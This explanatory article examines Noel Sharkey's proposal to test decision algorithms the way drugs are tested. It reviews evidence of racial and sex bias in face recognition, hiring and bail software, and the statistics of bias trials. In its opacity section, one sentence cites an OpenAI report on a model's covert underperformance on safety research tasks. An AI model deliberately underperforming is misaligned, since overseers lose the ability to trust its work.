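# Noel Sharkey's call to test decision algorithms like pharmaceuticals

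## What did Noel Sharkey ask for in December 2019?

In December 2019 Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of Sheffield, called for an immediate halt to all algorithms that make life-changing decisions about people. He told the Guardian newspaper that such software discriminated by race and sex, that the big technology companies knew it, and that none of them had solved the problem. He wanted the software to pass tests as rigorous as those for a new drug before anyone relied on it again.

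Sharkey became known as a researcher for his early work on neural computing, in which programs learn by adjusting the connections in a network of simple units, and on genetic algorithms, which search for a solution by varying and selecting candidates. His author profile at the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Noel Sharkey*, lists posts at Yale, Stanford, Essex, Exeter and Sheffield, and a long run as head judge of the BBC television series Robot Wars. Since 2006 he has worked mainly on the ethics and law of robots and AI. At the time of the interview he chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. He also co-directed the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which he had co-founded.

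Sharkey uses "decision algorithm" to mean software to which an organisation hands over a decision about a person. In the interview he named job interviews, welfare, bail and prison, according to Computing's *AI expert calls for end to use of 'racially biased' algorithms*. In an essay two months later he added passport applications and suggested that worse could come at border control. An earlier magazine article, Sharkey (2018) in *Responsible RAS*, gives an idea of what he meant. It describes software that interviews job candidates over their phones for large companies such as Unilever. The software records the answers, collects 25,000 data points on tone of voice and expression, and scores candidates by their similarity to employees who are already successful at the company. The employer then uses the score to help decide whom to recruit. The system learns what a good candidate sounds like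 from past examples, its training data, rather than from rules that someone has written.

It is debatable how much of the decision the software makes. The RSA, a British society that works on social policy, called the phrase "automated decision" misleading in *Computer says no part 1 algorithmic bias* (2018), because in most cases a person decides using the computer's output. If Sharkey's halt had covered only computers that decide alone, it would have affected rather little. His examples make sense only if "automated decision" also includes software that strongly influences a human decision.

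### The terms of the proposal

Sharkey first called for a halt, saying that decision algorithms "should stop immediately", and he made no exception for systems with a good record. He said the algorithms were not working and had turned out to be biased, reasons that FEED's *Fighting AI bias* (2020) quotes at more length than Computing does. Bias here means a systematic difference in how an algorithm treats or misjudges groups of people. He had discussed the problem with Google and Microsoft, and he credited both companies with several years of trying to solve it.

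Sharkey wanted developers to test each system on millions of people, "or at least hundreds of thousands", until it showed "no major inbuilt bias". He compared this to the testing of drugs for human consumption.

He presented this as a change of mind. He said he had always been "very light on regulation" because he believed it stifles innovation, but had then realised that "some innovations are well worth stifling, or at least holding back a bit". His demand was forceful partly because he was admitting this after decades of building the technology.

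### How regulators test drugs

A new drug reaches patients in stages, after work on animals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the usual course in *Step 3*, its guide to clinical research:

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, healthy or with the condition | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
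| 2 | Up to several hundred with the condition | Several months to 2 years | Efficacy, side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 with the condition | 1 to 4 years | Benefit to a specific population, rarer or long-term side effects | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand with the condition | After approval | Safety once the drug is on the market | |

Multiplied together, those shares mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs entering phase 1 get through phase 3. The large trials normally include a control group, which receives a placebo or the existing treatment, so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from what would have happened anyway.

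British law puts the burden of proof on a medicine's maker. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012), the licensing authority may approve a medicine only if it thinks the applicant has established that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The authority may later revoke or suspend the licence if it comes to think that the medicine is harmful or ineffective, or that the application was incorrect.

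Sharkey's test would be much larger than a phase 3 drug trial, but much narrower in one respect. "Hundreds of thousands" of people means at least about 200,000, which is more than sixty times the largest phase 3 trial in the FDA's range. He did not explain the figure, but presumably he thought that a test for bias needs enough people from each minority, not just enough people overall.

A large trial can still mislead, though, and the FDA's leaders have since made a similar argument about drugs. In 2019 the agency's standard for approval was two large controlled trials. In February 2026 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that the default would be one such trial with confirmatory evidence. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former officials criticised how the agency had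 developed and announced the change. Makary and Prasad defended it by arguing that even two, three or four studies can mislead if the control group is poor or the outcome measured is dubious. The same is largely true of a trial of an algorithm on a million people, and Sharkey specified neither a control group nor an outcome beyond "bias".

Sharkey's pass mark is narrower than the one for medicines. A regulator can approve a medicine with known side effects because it weighs them against the benefits. Sharkey's criterion in the interview covers only the side effect, which is bias. He complained that decision algorithms were "not working", but the test he described doesn't require them to work, and software that granted bail at random would pass it. He probably didn't want this. He was speaking to a reporter about bias and probably took accuracy for granted, but anyone who turned the proposal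 into a rule would have to add an accuracy requirement.

### From weapons to welfare

Sharkey had been talking about biased algorithms for more than two years before he asked for a halt, and the remedies he proposed changed considerably over that time. On 24 August 2017 he discussed sexism in machine learning on BBC Radio 4's Today programme, in an item listed as *AI Bias Against Women* (2017). At the time, he wanted "many more women coming into this field to solve it", as quoted in IBTimes' *Experts warn that Artificial Intelligence robot platforms are 'racist and sexist'*. By spring 2018, the introduction to his magazine article on interview software presented regulation as the way to manage discrimination by machines.

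So the change of mind he described to the Guardian had probably begun well before 2019. His earlier preference for light regulation also needs some qualification, because in December 2015 he called the British government's robotics policies "pathetic" in BuzzFeed News' *Rise Of Robots Means UK Is "Sleepwalking" Into Danger* (2015). He was talking about the dangers of robots in general, and he could have thought the policies weak without wanting strict rules for software, but the remark doesn't suggest that he wanted the government to stay out of robotics.

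Sharkey had already made most of his 2019 arguments in August 2018, in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post for the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He went through hiring, mortgages, bail, sentencing and face recognition, and noted that Google and Microsoft had looked for a solution without success. He used these cases to argue that if software misjudges women and people with darker skin in civilian life, where developers have had plenty of time to test it, nobody should trust it to pick targets in war. He ended by demanding only a precautionary approach to weapons and negotiations on a binding treaty to keep them under meaningful human control. He considered the civilian harm less serious because the victim of an unjust decision has at least some chance of getting it reversed, while a person wrongly killed by a weapon has none.

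On 2 April 2019 he gave a talk in Dublin titled "Algorithmic Injustice and Artificial Intelligence in Peace and War". Peacetime uses now came first. *Are robots out to get us?* (2019), a report of the evening by University College Dublin (UCD), is mostly about mortgages, insurance, job applications and police face recognition. He proposed a more diverse technology workforce and urgent research on how algorithms affect LGBTQ and non-binary people. His firm demand was still about weapons, which he said humans should always control. UCD recorded no call for drug-style tests or for a halt, though a short news item may well leave things out.

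The December interview therefore seems to be where the halt and the drug comparison entered his public position. He put them in his own words on 14 February 2020 in *Algorithmic Injustice*, an essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Green party. Much of the essay reuses his 2018 Red Cross post, changing the subject from weapons to decision algorithms. He had urged precaution in "the use of AI in weapons technology" and now urged it in "the outsourcing of decisions to computer algorithms". He also applied his warning against ambitious claims about "technologies of violence" to algorithms that affect people's lives. The essay keeps one sentence about weapons development, just before the new moral about decisions in general.

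Sharkey borrowed more than phrasing from his position on weapons. He had wanted a binding international instrument to guarantee human control of weapons, and he now wanted binding human rights instruments to ensure that humans make any civilian decision that significantly affects someone's life, "until, and unless" somebody shows that the algorithms can be validated. He also asked for the testing regime from the interview and added a requirement missing from the interview's published accounts. Companies would have to demonstrate that their products comply with equality laws, just as drug makers bear the burden of proof for their drugs.

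The interim rule has the same weakness as the weapons version. If, as the RSA maintained, a person already makes most "automated" decisions based on a computer's output, then many of the systems Sharkey objected to would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to decide, since an official who approves every computer recommendation is still making a decision. To have any effect, the rule would have to limit what the official may look at or how far the official may rely on it, and Sharkey did not address this.

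### Ban, moratorium or regulation?

Sharkey wanted a moratorium on decision algorithms, enforced by regulation, until they had passed large-scale tests. Computing and FEED both reported that he wanted the government to "ban" them, but "ban" is the reporters' word. In the passages they quote, he speaks of a "moratorium" and "strict regulation", and in the essay he asks for international regulation that would stop the use of these systems until they had passed such tests.

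The condition is harder to pin down. Sharkey told the Guardian that he wanted large-scale testing "until they find that solution", meaning a general cure for bias, which Google and Microsoft had failed to discover. Taken literally, this makes testing a stopgap while the research continues. But he also said the tests would end when a system shows no major bias, which suggests that each product could be released after passing its own tests, as each drug is. A careful developer with a clean product could then start collecting evidence immediately instead of waiting for the general cure. The comparison with drugs favours this second reading, since regulators don't hold back one drug until chemists have eliminated side effects from all of them, and it is also the more sensible policy. The essay doesn't quite settle the question, because it refers both to validating "decision algorithms" as a class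 and to algorithms that "prove fairness" through testing.

"Prove fairness" is also a stricter standard than the interview's "no major inbuilt bias", because on its face it rules out even minor bias. It is doubtful that any trial could prove this. A third standard, compliance with equality law, is the most usable because courts have experience in applying it. However, it would give different answers in different countries, which conflicts with his wish for international rules.

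Sharkey left three things unspecified that a drug regulator would have to settle before the first trial. First, he did not say who would run or judge the tests. He put the burden of proof on companies, but in the same essay he complained that firms selling software to the police insisted they had done well in in-house tests, and that outside organisations had to uncover the biases. Drug law deals with that conflict of interest by having the maker produce the evidence and a public authority rule on it, but he proposed no such authority for algorithms. Second, he did not choose a measure of bias. An algorithm can refuse two groups equally often and still make more mistakes about one of them. Third, he set no threshold. If a system wrongly turned down 10 per cent of qualified white applicants and 12 per cent of qualified black ones, a tester could not determine from his interview or essay whether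 that gap was "major".

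## Why did he think these algorithms discriminate by race and sex?

Sharkey gave four reasons: training data preserve old social values, machine learning ignores minorities, an unrepresentative group of people writes the software, and nobody can see how the software reaches its decisions. He set them out in his 2018 post for the ICRC and repeated them more briefly in his 2020 essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. They are not equally convincing, and the last isn't strictly a cause of discrimination. Most of his statistics came from face recognition, and he misread the most striking one.

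### Old values in the training data

Much training data comes from the internet, which Sharkey argued preserves attitudes that society is leaving behind. His main example was studies of word association that found "man" linked with boss, president, leader and director, and "woman" with helper, assistant, employee and aide. He also wrote that Google searches for names like Leroy and Keisha brought up advertisements associated with crime, while searches for Brad and Katie brought up contact details.

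Word2Vec, a popular program for processing text, shows how this can happen. It represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. If "programmer" occurs mostly in sentences about men, its numbers end up closer to those for "man". *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which Word2Vec completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Software that uses those numbers to read job applications could mark down a woman who applies for a programming job, even though nobody programmed it to consider sex.

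The associations are well established. It is less clear how much they affect real decisions, and Sharkey cited no measurement of that. He also did not separate attitudes from historical facts. An image search for great physicists returns mostly men partly because universities and laboratories kept women out, and more enlightened writing on the web would not change that.

Many of the systems Sharkey wanted to stop were probably trained on little data from the internet. The interview software he had described in 2018 was trained on data about a company's own successful employees. Such data can also preserve discrimination, because a company that has mostly promoted men will supply mostly male examples of success. But in that case the problem is in the employer's own records, which the employer can check.

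### Minorities as outliers

Engineers like machine learning partly because it smooths out irregularities. A robot arm can learn a smooth movement from shaky examples. Sharkey argued that in data about people, the outliers it smooths out may be people from an ethnic minority or a sex with few examples.

He illustrated this with a demonstration by Google, which trained a system on people's drawings of shoes. Most people drew plain shoes or trainers, and a few drew high heels. The system classed high heels as "not shoes".

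A learning algorithm usually adjusts itself to reduce its total error over all the examples. Suppose 95 of 100 drawings show flat shoes and 5 show high heels. A rule that accepts only flat shoes is right 95% of the time, so learning to recognize heels would reduce the total error only a little. If heels look different enough from other shoes, the algorithm may never learn to recognize them.

This is probably Sharkey's soundest explanation, at least for faces. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. But these sets were used for testing, and the companies in the study did not disclose their training data, so the link to training data is an inference.

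Developers can do more about underrepresentation in the training data than about the other causes, which counts against Sharkey's view that nobody had a solution. They can collect more drawings of high heels, or make mistakes on heels count for more during training. This doesn't work when the recorded outcomes are unfair, because a system trained on more unjust rejections of black applicants will learn the injustice better. More and better data should help with face recognition, where the correct answer is a matter of fact.

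### Programmers

In 2018 Sharkey listed the unconscious bias of programmers, and of the people who label the data, as a common cause of this discrimination. In Dublin the next year he called the programmer's ethnicity and gender "crucial", according to UCD, and said that women made up 20% of workers in Silicon Valley and 11% in the British technology industry. He showed a video of a soap dispenser in a New York hotel that gave soap to a white hand but not to a black one. By 2020 he ranked programmers as a secondary cause, behind what deep learning systems pick up from their data.

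The workforce explanation deserved to be demoted. His figures show that the industry is unrepresentative, but he cited no comparison of products from differently composed teams, which would be needed to show that this affects the software. The soap dispenser may not have used machine learning. Its failure suggests that nobody tried it on dark skin before selling it.

"Thoughtlessness", a term Sharkey added in 2020, seems a better description than unconscious bias. Joy Buolamwini, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had to put on a white mask before face software could find her face. Some of the trouble starts with the camera, because manufacturers often choose default settings that expose light skin better than dark. A more diverse team would probably notice such faults sooner, but systematic testing on a diverse sample would catch them more reliably, whoever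 wrote the code.

### Opacity

After training, a system consists of large matrices of numbers. Sharkey wrote that nobody had found a general way to use these numbers to work out which features had led to a decision, and he called this "the dark recess where bias lives". In the shoe example, a developer would struggle to tell whether the system relied on heel height, laces or shiny material.

Opacity makes bias harder to trace and repair, but it doesn't cause bias, since a rule that anyone can read may also discriminate. It hardly stops testers from detecting bias, because they can feed in photographs of known people and count the mistakes for each group. Outsiders found most of the problems Sharkey cited this way.

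Researchers can interpret trained networks better than they could when Sharkey wrote. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, for example, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Explaining a particular behaviour is still difficult, and OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that it had not found the exact cause of a drop in one model's performance.

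### The evidence from face software

Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial products in April and May 2017. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The software had to say whether each face was male or female. These are the shares it got wrong:

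| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than those from South Africa. To check whether this caused the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose pictures were consistent and of good resolution. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%.

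Sharkey summarised the results as "the lighter the skin the more accurate", which is roughly right, although the Chinese product Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. The bigger problem is that he used the results as evidence about face recognition, even though the software only guessed people's sex, as he correctly said. Buolamwini and Gebru were more careful, and said that others still had to find out whether the same gaps appear when software identifies people.

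The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did test identification. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU had used Amazon's Rekognition, on its default settings, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, just over 5% of the 535 searched for, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

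Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 false matches among 107 members of colour and 17 among 428 white members, or false positive rates of roughly 10% and 4%. The sample is small, but chance would seldom produce a gap that large. These are the most useful of the numbers Sharkey cited about face recognition, because they allow a comparison between groups. But they come from one product at its default setting, and a stricter setting would have produced fewer false matches.

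### The 95% figure

Sharkey drew on figures from the British privacy group Big Brother Watch. Police had begun to scan crowds with cameras that compare each face with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. The group's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018) used freedom of information requests to find out how often the matches were right. At London's Metropolitan Police, 102 of 104 matches were wrong. At South Wales Police, 2,451 of 2,685 were wrong.

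The group said that an average of 95% of matches were wrong. This seems to be the simple average of 98% for London and 91% for South Wales, which gives a hundred or so matches in London the same weight as more than 2,600 in Wales. Of the two forces' combined matches, 91.5% were wrong.

Sharkey first explained the figure correctly, writing that only 5% of the people identified were the right person. But he then described the Met's result as "only 2% correct recognition accuracy", and in Dublin he said that "the best they did was 5% accuracy", although 9% of South Wales's matches were correct. He also attributed the 2% to the Notting Hill Carnival, an African-Caribbean festival, although the figure covered all the Met's trials. He said that 95% of the people police were "pulling out of crowds" were innocent, but South Wales officers had stopped only 31 of the 2,451 people the software had wrongly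 matched.

The word "accuracy" is the more serious mistake. The 95% is a false match share, the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends heavily on how rare wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera, 50 of them are on the watchlist, and the software correctly flags 45 of those. It also wrongly flags 1.7% of the other 49,950, which adds about 850 false alerts. About 95% of the 895 alerts are then wrong, even though the software found 90% of the wanted people and was right about more than 98% of the crowd.

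If 5,000 of the 50,000 were on the watchlist, the same software would produce 4,500 correct alerts and 765 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts would be wrong.

In a more extreme case since then, British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false match share was 100%, but the false positive rate was about 0.0003%. It is reasonable to conclude that the exercise wasted police time, but not that the software was bad at telling faces apart.

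The false match share also gives very little information about bias. In the example, suppose half of the people not on the watchlist are black and half are white. The software might wrongly flag 1.7% of each group, or 3% of the black people and 0.4% of the white people. Both cases give about 850 false alerts and a false match share of 95%. Telling them apart requires a false positive rate for each group, which the police didn't have. Met officers told Big Brother Watch that they would not record the ethnicity of the people identified, because they considered it unnecessary. Sharkey's argument would have been stronger if he had attacked that refusal.

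### What later tests found

NIST, the US standards agency, supplied much of the missing evidence in the same month as Sharkey's interview. It tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from government databases. Most algorithms gave 10 to 100 times more false matches for black women than for white men, according to a summary by the civil liberties site Privacy SOS. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from the results in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), which emphasised that some highly accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives when searching a database.

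Both readings of the study are fair, since one describes the typical product and the other describes the best. The best products are evidence against Sharkey's claim that nobody had a solution, at least for this task, but the typical product matters more to someone whose local police force has already bought one. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps persist in NIST's latest tests of software that checks whether two photographs show the same person.

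Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has published a particularly clear example. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software that British police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It varied the threshold, the similarity score above which two photographs count as a match, and recorded how often the software found somebody who was in the database and how often it "found" somebody who wasn't:

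| Threshold | Correctly found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.8, the false positive rate for black men was only 0.4%, so black women account for nearly all of the excess among black people. The sex classifiers in 2017 were wrong most often about a similar group. At 0.9 the false positives disappear, but the software finds only 98% of the Asian people it should find, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people. Police can therefore remove the difference in false positives by raising the setting, if they accept fewer matches. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* found that they had resisted doing so.

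The laboratory also calculated whose photographs would wrongly come up as the best match at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for people from every group, 37% of the wrongly matched photographs would show black women and 4% white men. If the searches followed the pattern of arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. Whom police search for can therefore affect who comes under suspicion more than bias in the algorithm does, and Sharkey does not include this among his four causes.

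Cameras that scan crowds have improved a great deal since he wrote about them. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that one such system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist and gave a false alert for one passer-by in 5,700, about a hundredth of the rate in the example above. The differences between groups at that setting were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. But only three of the volunteers triggered a false alert even when the laboratory used a watchlist ten times as long, so the test could have missed a sizeable bias. The differences in false alerts were significant at a looser setting.

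The Met's own record has changed even more, with false alerts falling from 87.5% of all its alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records reported by the South West Londoner. Sharkey's description of police software as nearly always wrong no longer fits the Met, which he used as his worst case.

His suspicion about race has held up better. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved black people, which the force called statistically insignificant. Whether the result is significant depends on who walked past. Chance would produce eight or more black people among ten about 5% of the time if half of the passers-by were black, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The Met's explanation therefore works only if black people made up around half of those it scanned. Even a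 real difference might come from the watchlist, since a list with many black faces on it gives black passers-by more chances to resemble somebody.

### Hiring

Employers now use language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, to assess job applications. Sharkey's argument about old values on the internet applies more directly to these models than to most of the software he was discussing in 2018, and it suggests that they would discriminate against women.

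Experiments have mostly found otherwise. An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had several models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored black men lower. The researchers estimated that this would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details such as the company's name and an instruction to be selective. Their models then favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

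These models do treat people differently by race and sex, as Sharkey said, but not always in the direction he expected. Developers may have overcorrected for the associations in the text, though neither experiment establishes that. Karvonen and Marks also found the parts of the models' internal calculations that represented race and sex, and reduced the differences to below 2.5% by neutralising them. This is some evidence against his view that nobody can reach the bias. But the two experiments gave opposite results on whether black men gain or lose, so an employer can't assume that a result from one model and one set of instructions will hold for another.

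## Could a drug-style trial show that an algorithm is unbiased?

No trial could show that an algorithm has no bias at all, but a big enough one could show that one kind of bias is smaller than a stated amount, at least where the trial was held. That would be useful, and it usually takes far fewer people than Sharkey thought. But a regulator would first have to choose how to measure bias and what threshold to set, which Sharkey left open.

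Testers need only photographs of known people to test face recognition, but software that predicts behaviour is harder to test. If an employer turns down an applicant, nobody finds out how well she would have done the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

### Two designs

The philosopher Carissa Véliz proposed a way around this in Harvard Business Review (2021). An employer would divide applicants into two groups, and the algorithm would score everybody. The employer would act on the scores in one group and let human recruiters decide in the other. If low-scoring people in the second group went on to have successful careers, that would be good evidence that the algorithm was faulty.

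Véliz worried about self-fulfilling predictions. If many employers use the same software and it gives an applicant a low score, the applicant may stay unemployed, which will then look like proof that the software was right.

The design only partly solves the problem, because human recruiters reject people too. Suppose they hire 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the algorithm would have rejected 40 of those 100. The employer learns how the 40 perform but learns nothing about the applicants whom both would have rejected. The 40 are also likely to be better than the others the algorithm would have rejected, since the recruiters presumably saw something in them that the software missed. An employer could fix this by hiring some applicants at random, but few employers would agree.

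*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to Véliz's design. It tested software from micro1, a recruitment company with which two of the researchers are affiliated. The software interviewed 1,108 applicants for technical jobs, and recruiters saw its reports on a random selection of them. Hiring managers, who didn't know which applicants had reports, then passed 46% of those shortlisted with one and 29% of those shortlisted without. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. The researchers did not observe long-run job performance, the outcome Véliz cared about.

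Belenguer (2022), in *AI bias*, keeps closer to the vocabulary of drug testing and gives AI four phases like those of a medicine. In phase I, the developer checks the data and looks for bias in a closed virtual environment. In phase II, the developer tests again in a secure but open one. Phase III is a "bias impact assessment". Phase IV is general use, with monitoring, feedback from affected groups and compensation for people the system harms.

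The parallel with drug trials fails at phase III, where the developer identifies the system's stakeholders and checks it against four values (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) instead of running a controlled comparison. This may well uncover problems, but an algorithm could pass all four phases and still make worse decisions than the clerks it replaced. Véliz's proposal is much closer to a drug trial, even though it has no phases.

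### How many people would it take?

Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of the white people and 11% of the black people who lack the trait it is looking for. A standard formula gives the number of people a tester needs in each group to detect that difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of finding a real one. The formula gives about 14,700 people per group, all of whom must lack the trait, because only people without it can be false positives. If 30% of each group have the trait, the tester has to recruit about 42,000 people in total.

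Sharkey's "hundreds of thousands" makes more sense if the tester takes people as they come. If a share s of them belong to the minority, whose rate is p₁, the total becomes:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/s + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − s)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Minority's share of the sample | People needed, all without the trait |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 29,500 |
| 10% | about 85,000 |
| 1% | about 775,000 |

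In the last row, only about 7,750 of the 775,000 people belong to the minority. The tester knows the majority's rate almost exactly but the minority's only roughly, and testing more of the majority barely helps. Sharkey's figure is about right for a random sample with a small minority, but a competent tester would recruit more heavily from the minority. Making the two groups equal in size cuts the total by 96%.

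The size of the gap affects the number of people needed even more. Detecting a gap between 10% and 12% takes only about 3,800 people per group. To get separate results for black women, for example, a tester needs enough black women, not just enough black people and enough women. The number also depends on the standard of proof. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, would limit the risk of a false alarm to 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which raises the 14,700 people per group to about 25,000.

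These calculations are for detecting bias, but Sharkey wanted to show its absence. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that, because a small enough trial can miss even a large one. The tester has to choose a margin and show that the gap between the groups is smaller. If both groups really have a rate of 10%, showing that the gap is below one percentage point takes about 15,400 people per group. Halving the margin quadruples that number, and no finite trial could show that the gap is exactly zero.

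### Which kind of bias?

The formula so far assumes that bias means unequal false positive rates. There are other reasonable definitions, and an algorithm usually can't be unbiased under all of them.

The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be true, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

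FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who will reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the system does not flag.

Suppose a system assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend. In both groups, 70% of its flags are correct and it misses 30% of reoffenders. In the first group, it catches 350 of the 500 reoffenders. For 70% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 150 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, it catches 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700 people, a rate of about 13%. People who don't reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the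 first group, although flags are equally likely to be correct in both.

Suppose the developer now brings the false positive rate to 20% in both groups and still misses 30% of reoffenders in each. Of the people flagged, 78% will reoffend in the first group but only 60% in the second. More data won't resolve this conflict, which disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

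In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, according to Chouldechova. If flags were equally reliable for both groups and the program missed the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The higher rate may still be unacceptable, because recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest, and a flagged defendant who would not have reoffended has a fair complaint even if the difference in reoffending rates explains the disparity.

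A regulator therefore has to choose a measure, and the right one probably depends on what happens to the people an algorithm flags. The false positive rate matters a great deal if they are sent to jail, while missed cases matter more if they get extra help. Chouldechova thinks that flagging equal shares of each group suits employment, where the law may require it, but is hard to justify for predicting crime. No single test of bias would suit every use on Sharkey's list, which ran from job interviews to prison.

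### A trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, had almost finished a randomised trial of a decision algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, when Sharkey gave his interview. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. The algorithm uses criminal history and age to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. It does not use race or sex. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

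From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score in every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. This resembles Véliz's design, except that a human made the decision in both groups. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge granted signature bonds in 705 of 948 cases with the score and in 705 of 943 without it, so the score made almost no difference overall. Their counts give these shares of people who had to post cash bail:

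| Arrested people | Cases | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% |
| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% |

The gap between white and non-white men was 4.5 points without the score and 3.3 points with it. With so few cases, the score's true effect could plausibly range from narrowing the gap by ten points to widening it by eight. Imai and colleagues used a more careful measure, comparing men who would have behaved alike after the same decision, and again found no significant effect on racial differences. They didn't compare women by race because there were too few women. They found signs that the score widened the gap between the sexes, making the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men with a higher risk of violence.

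The final results came out four years later in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which likened the study to a drug trial. It reported that the score had moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the group with the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it, and the score made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

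Griffin and colleagues suggested two explanations. The score may have been poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones. Bail may also make little difference, since they estimated that it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. In that case, even a perfect algorithm would have achieved little.

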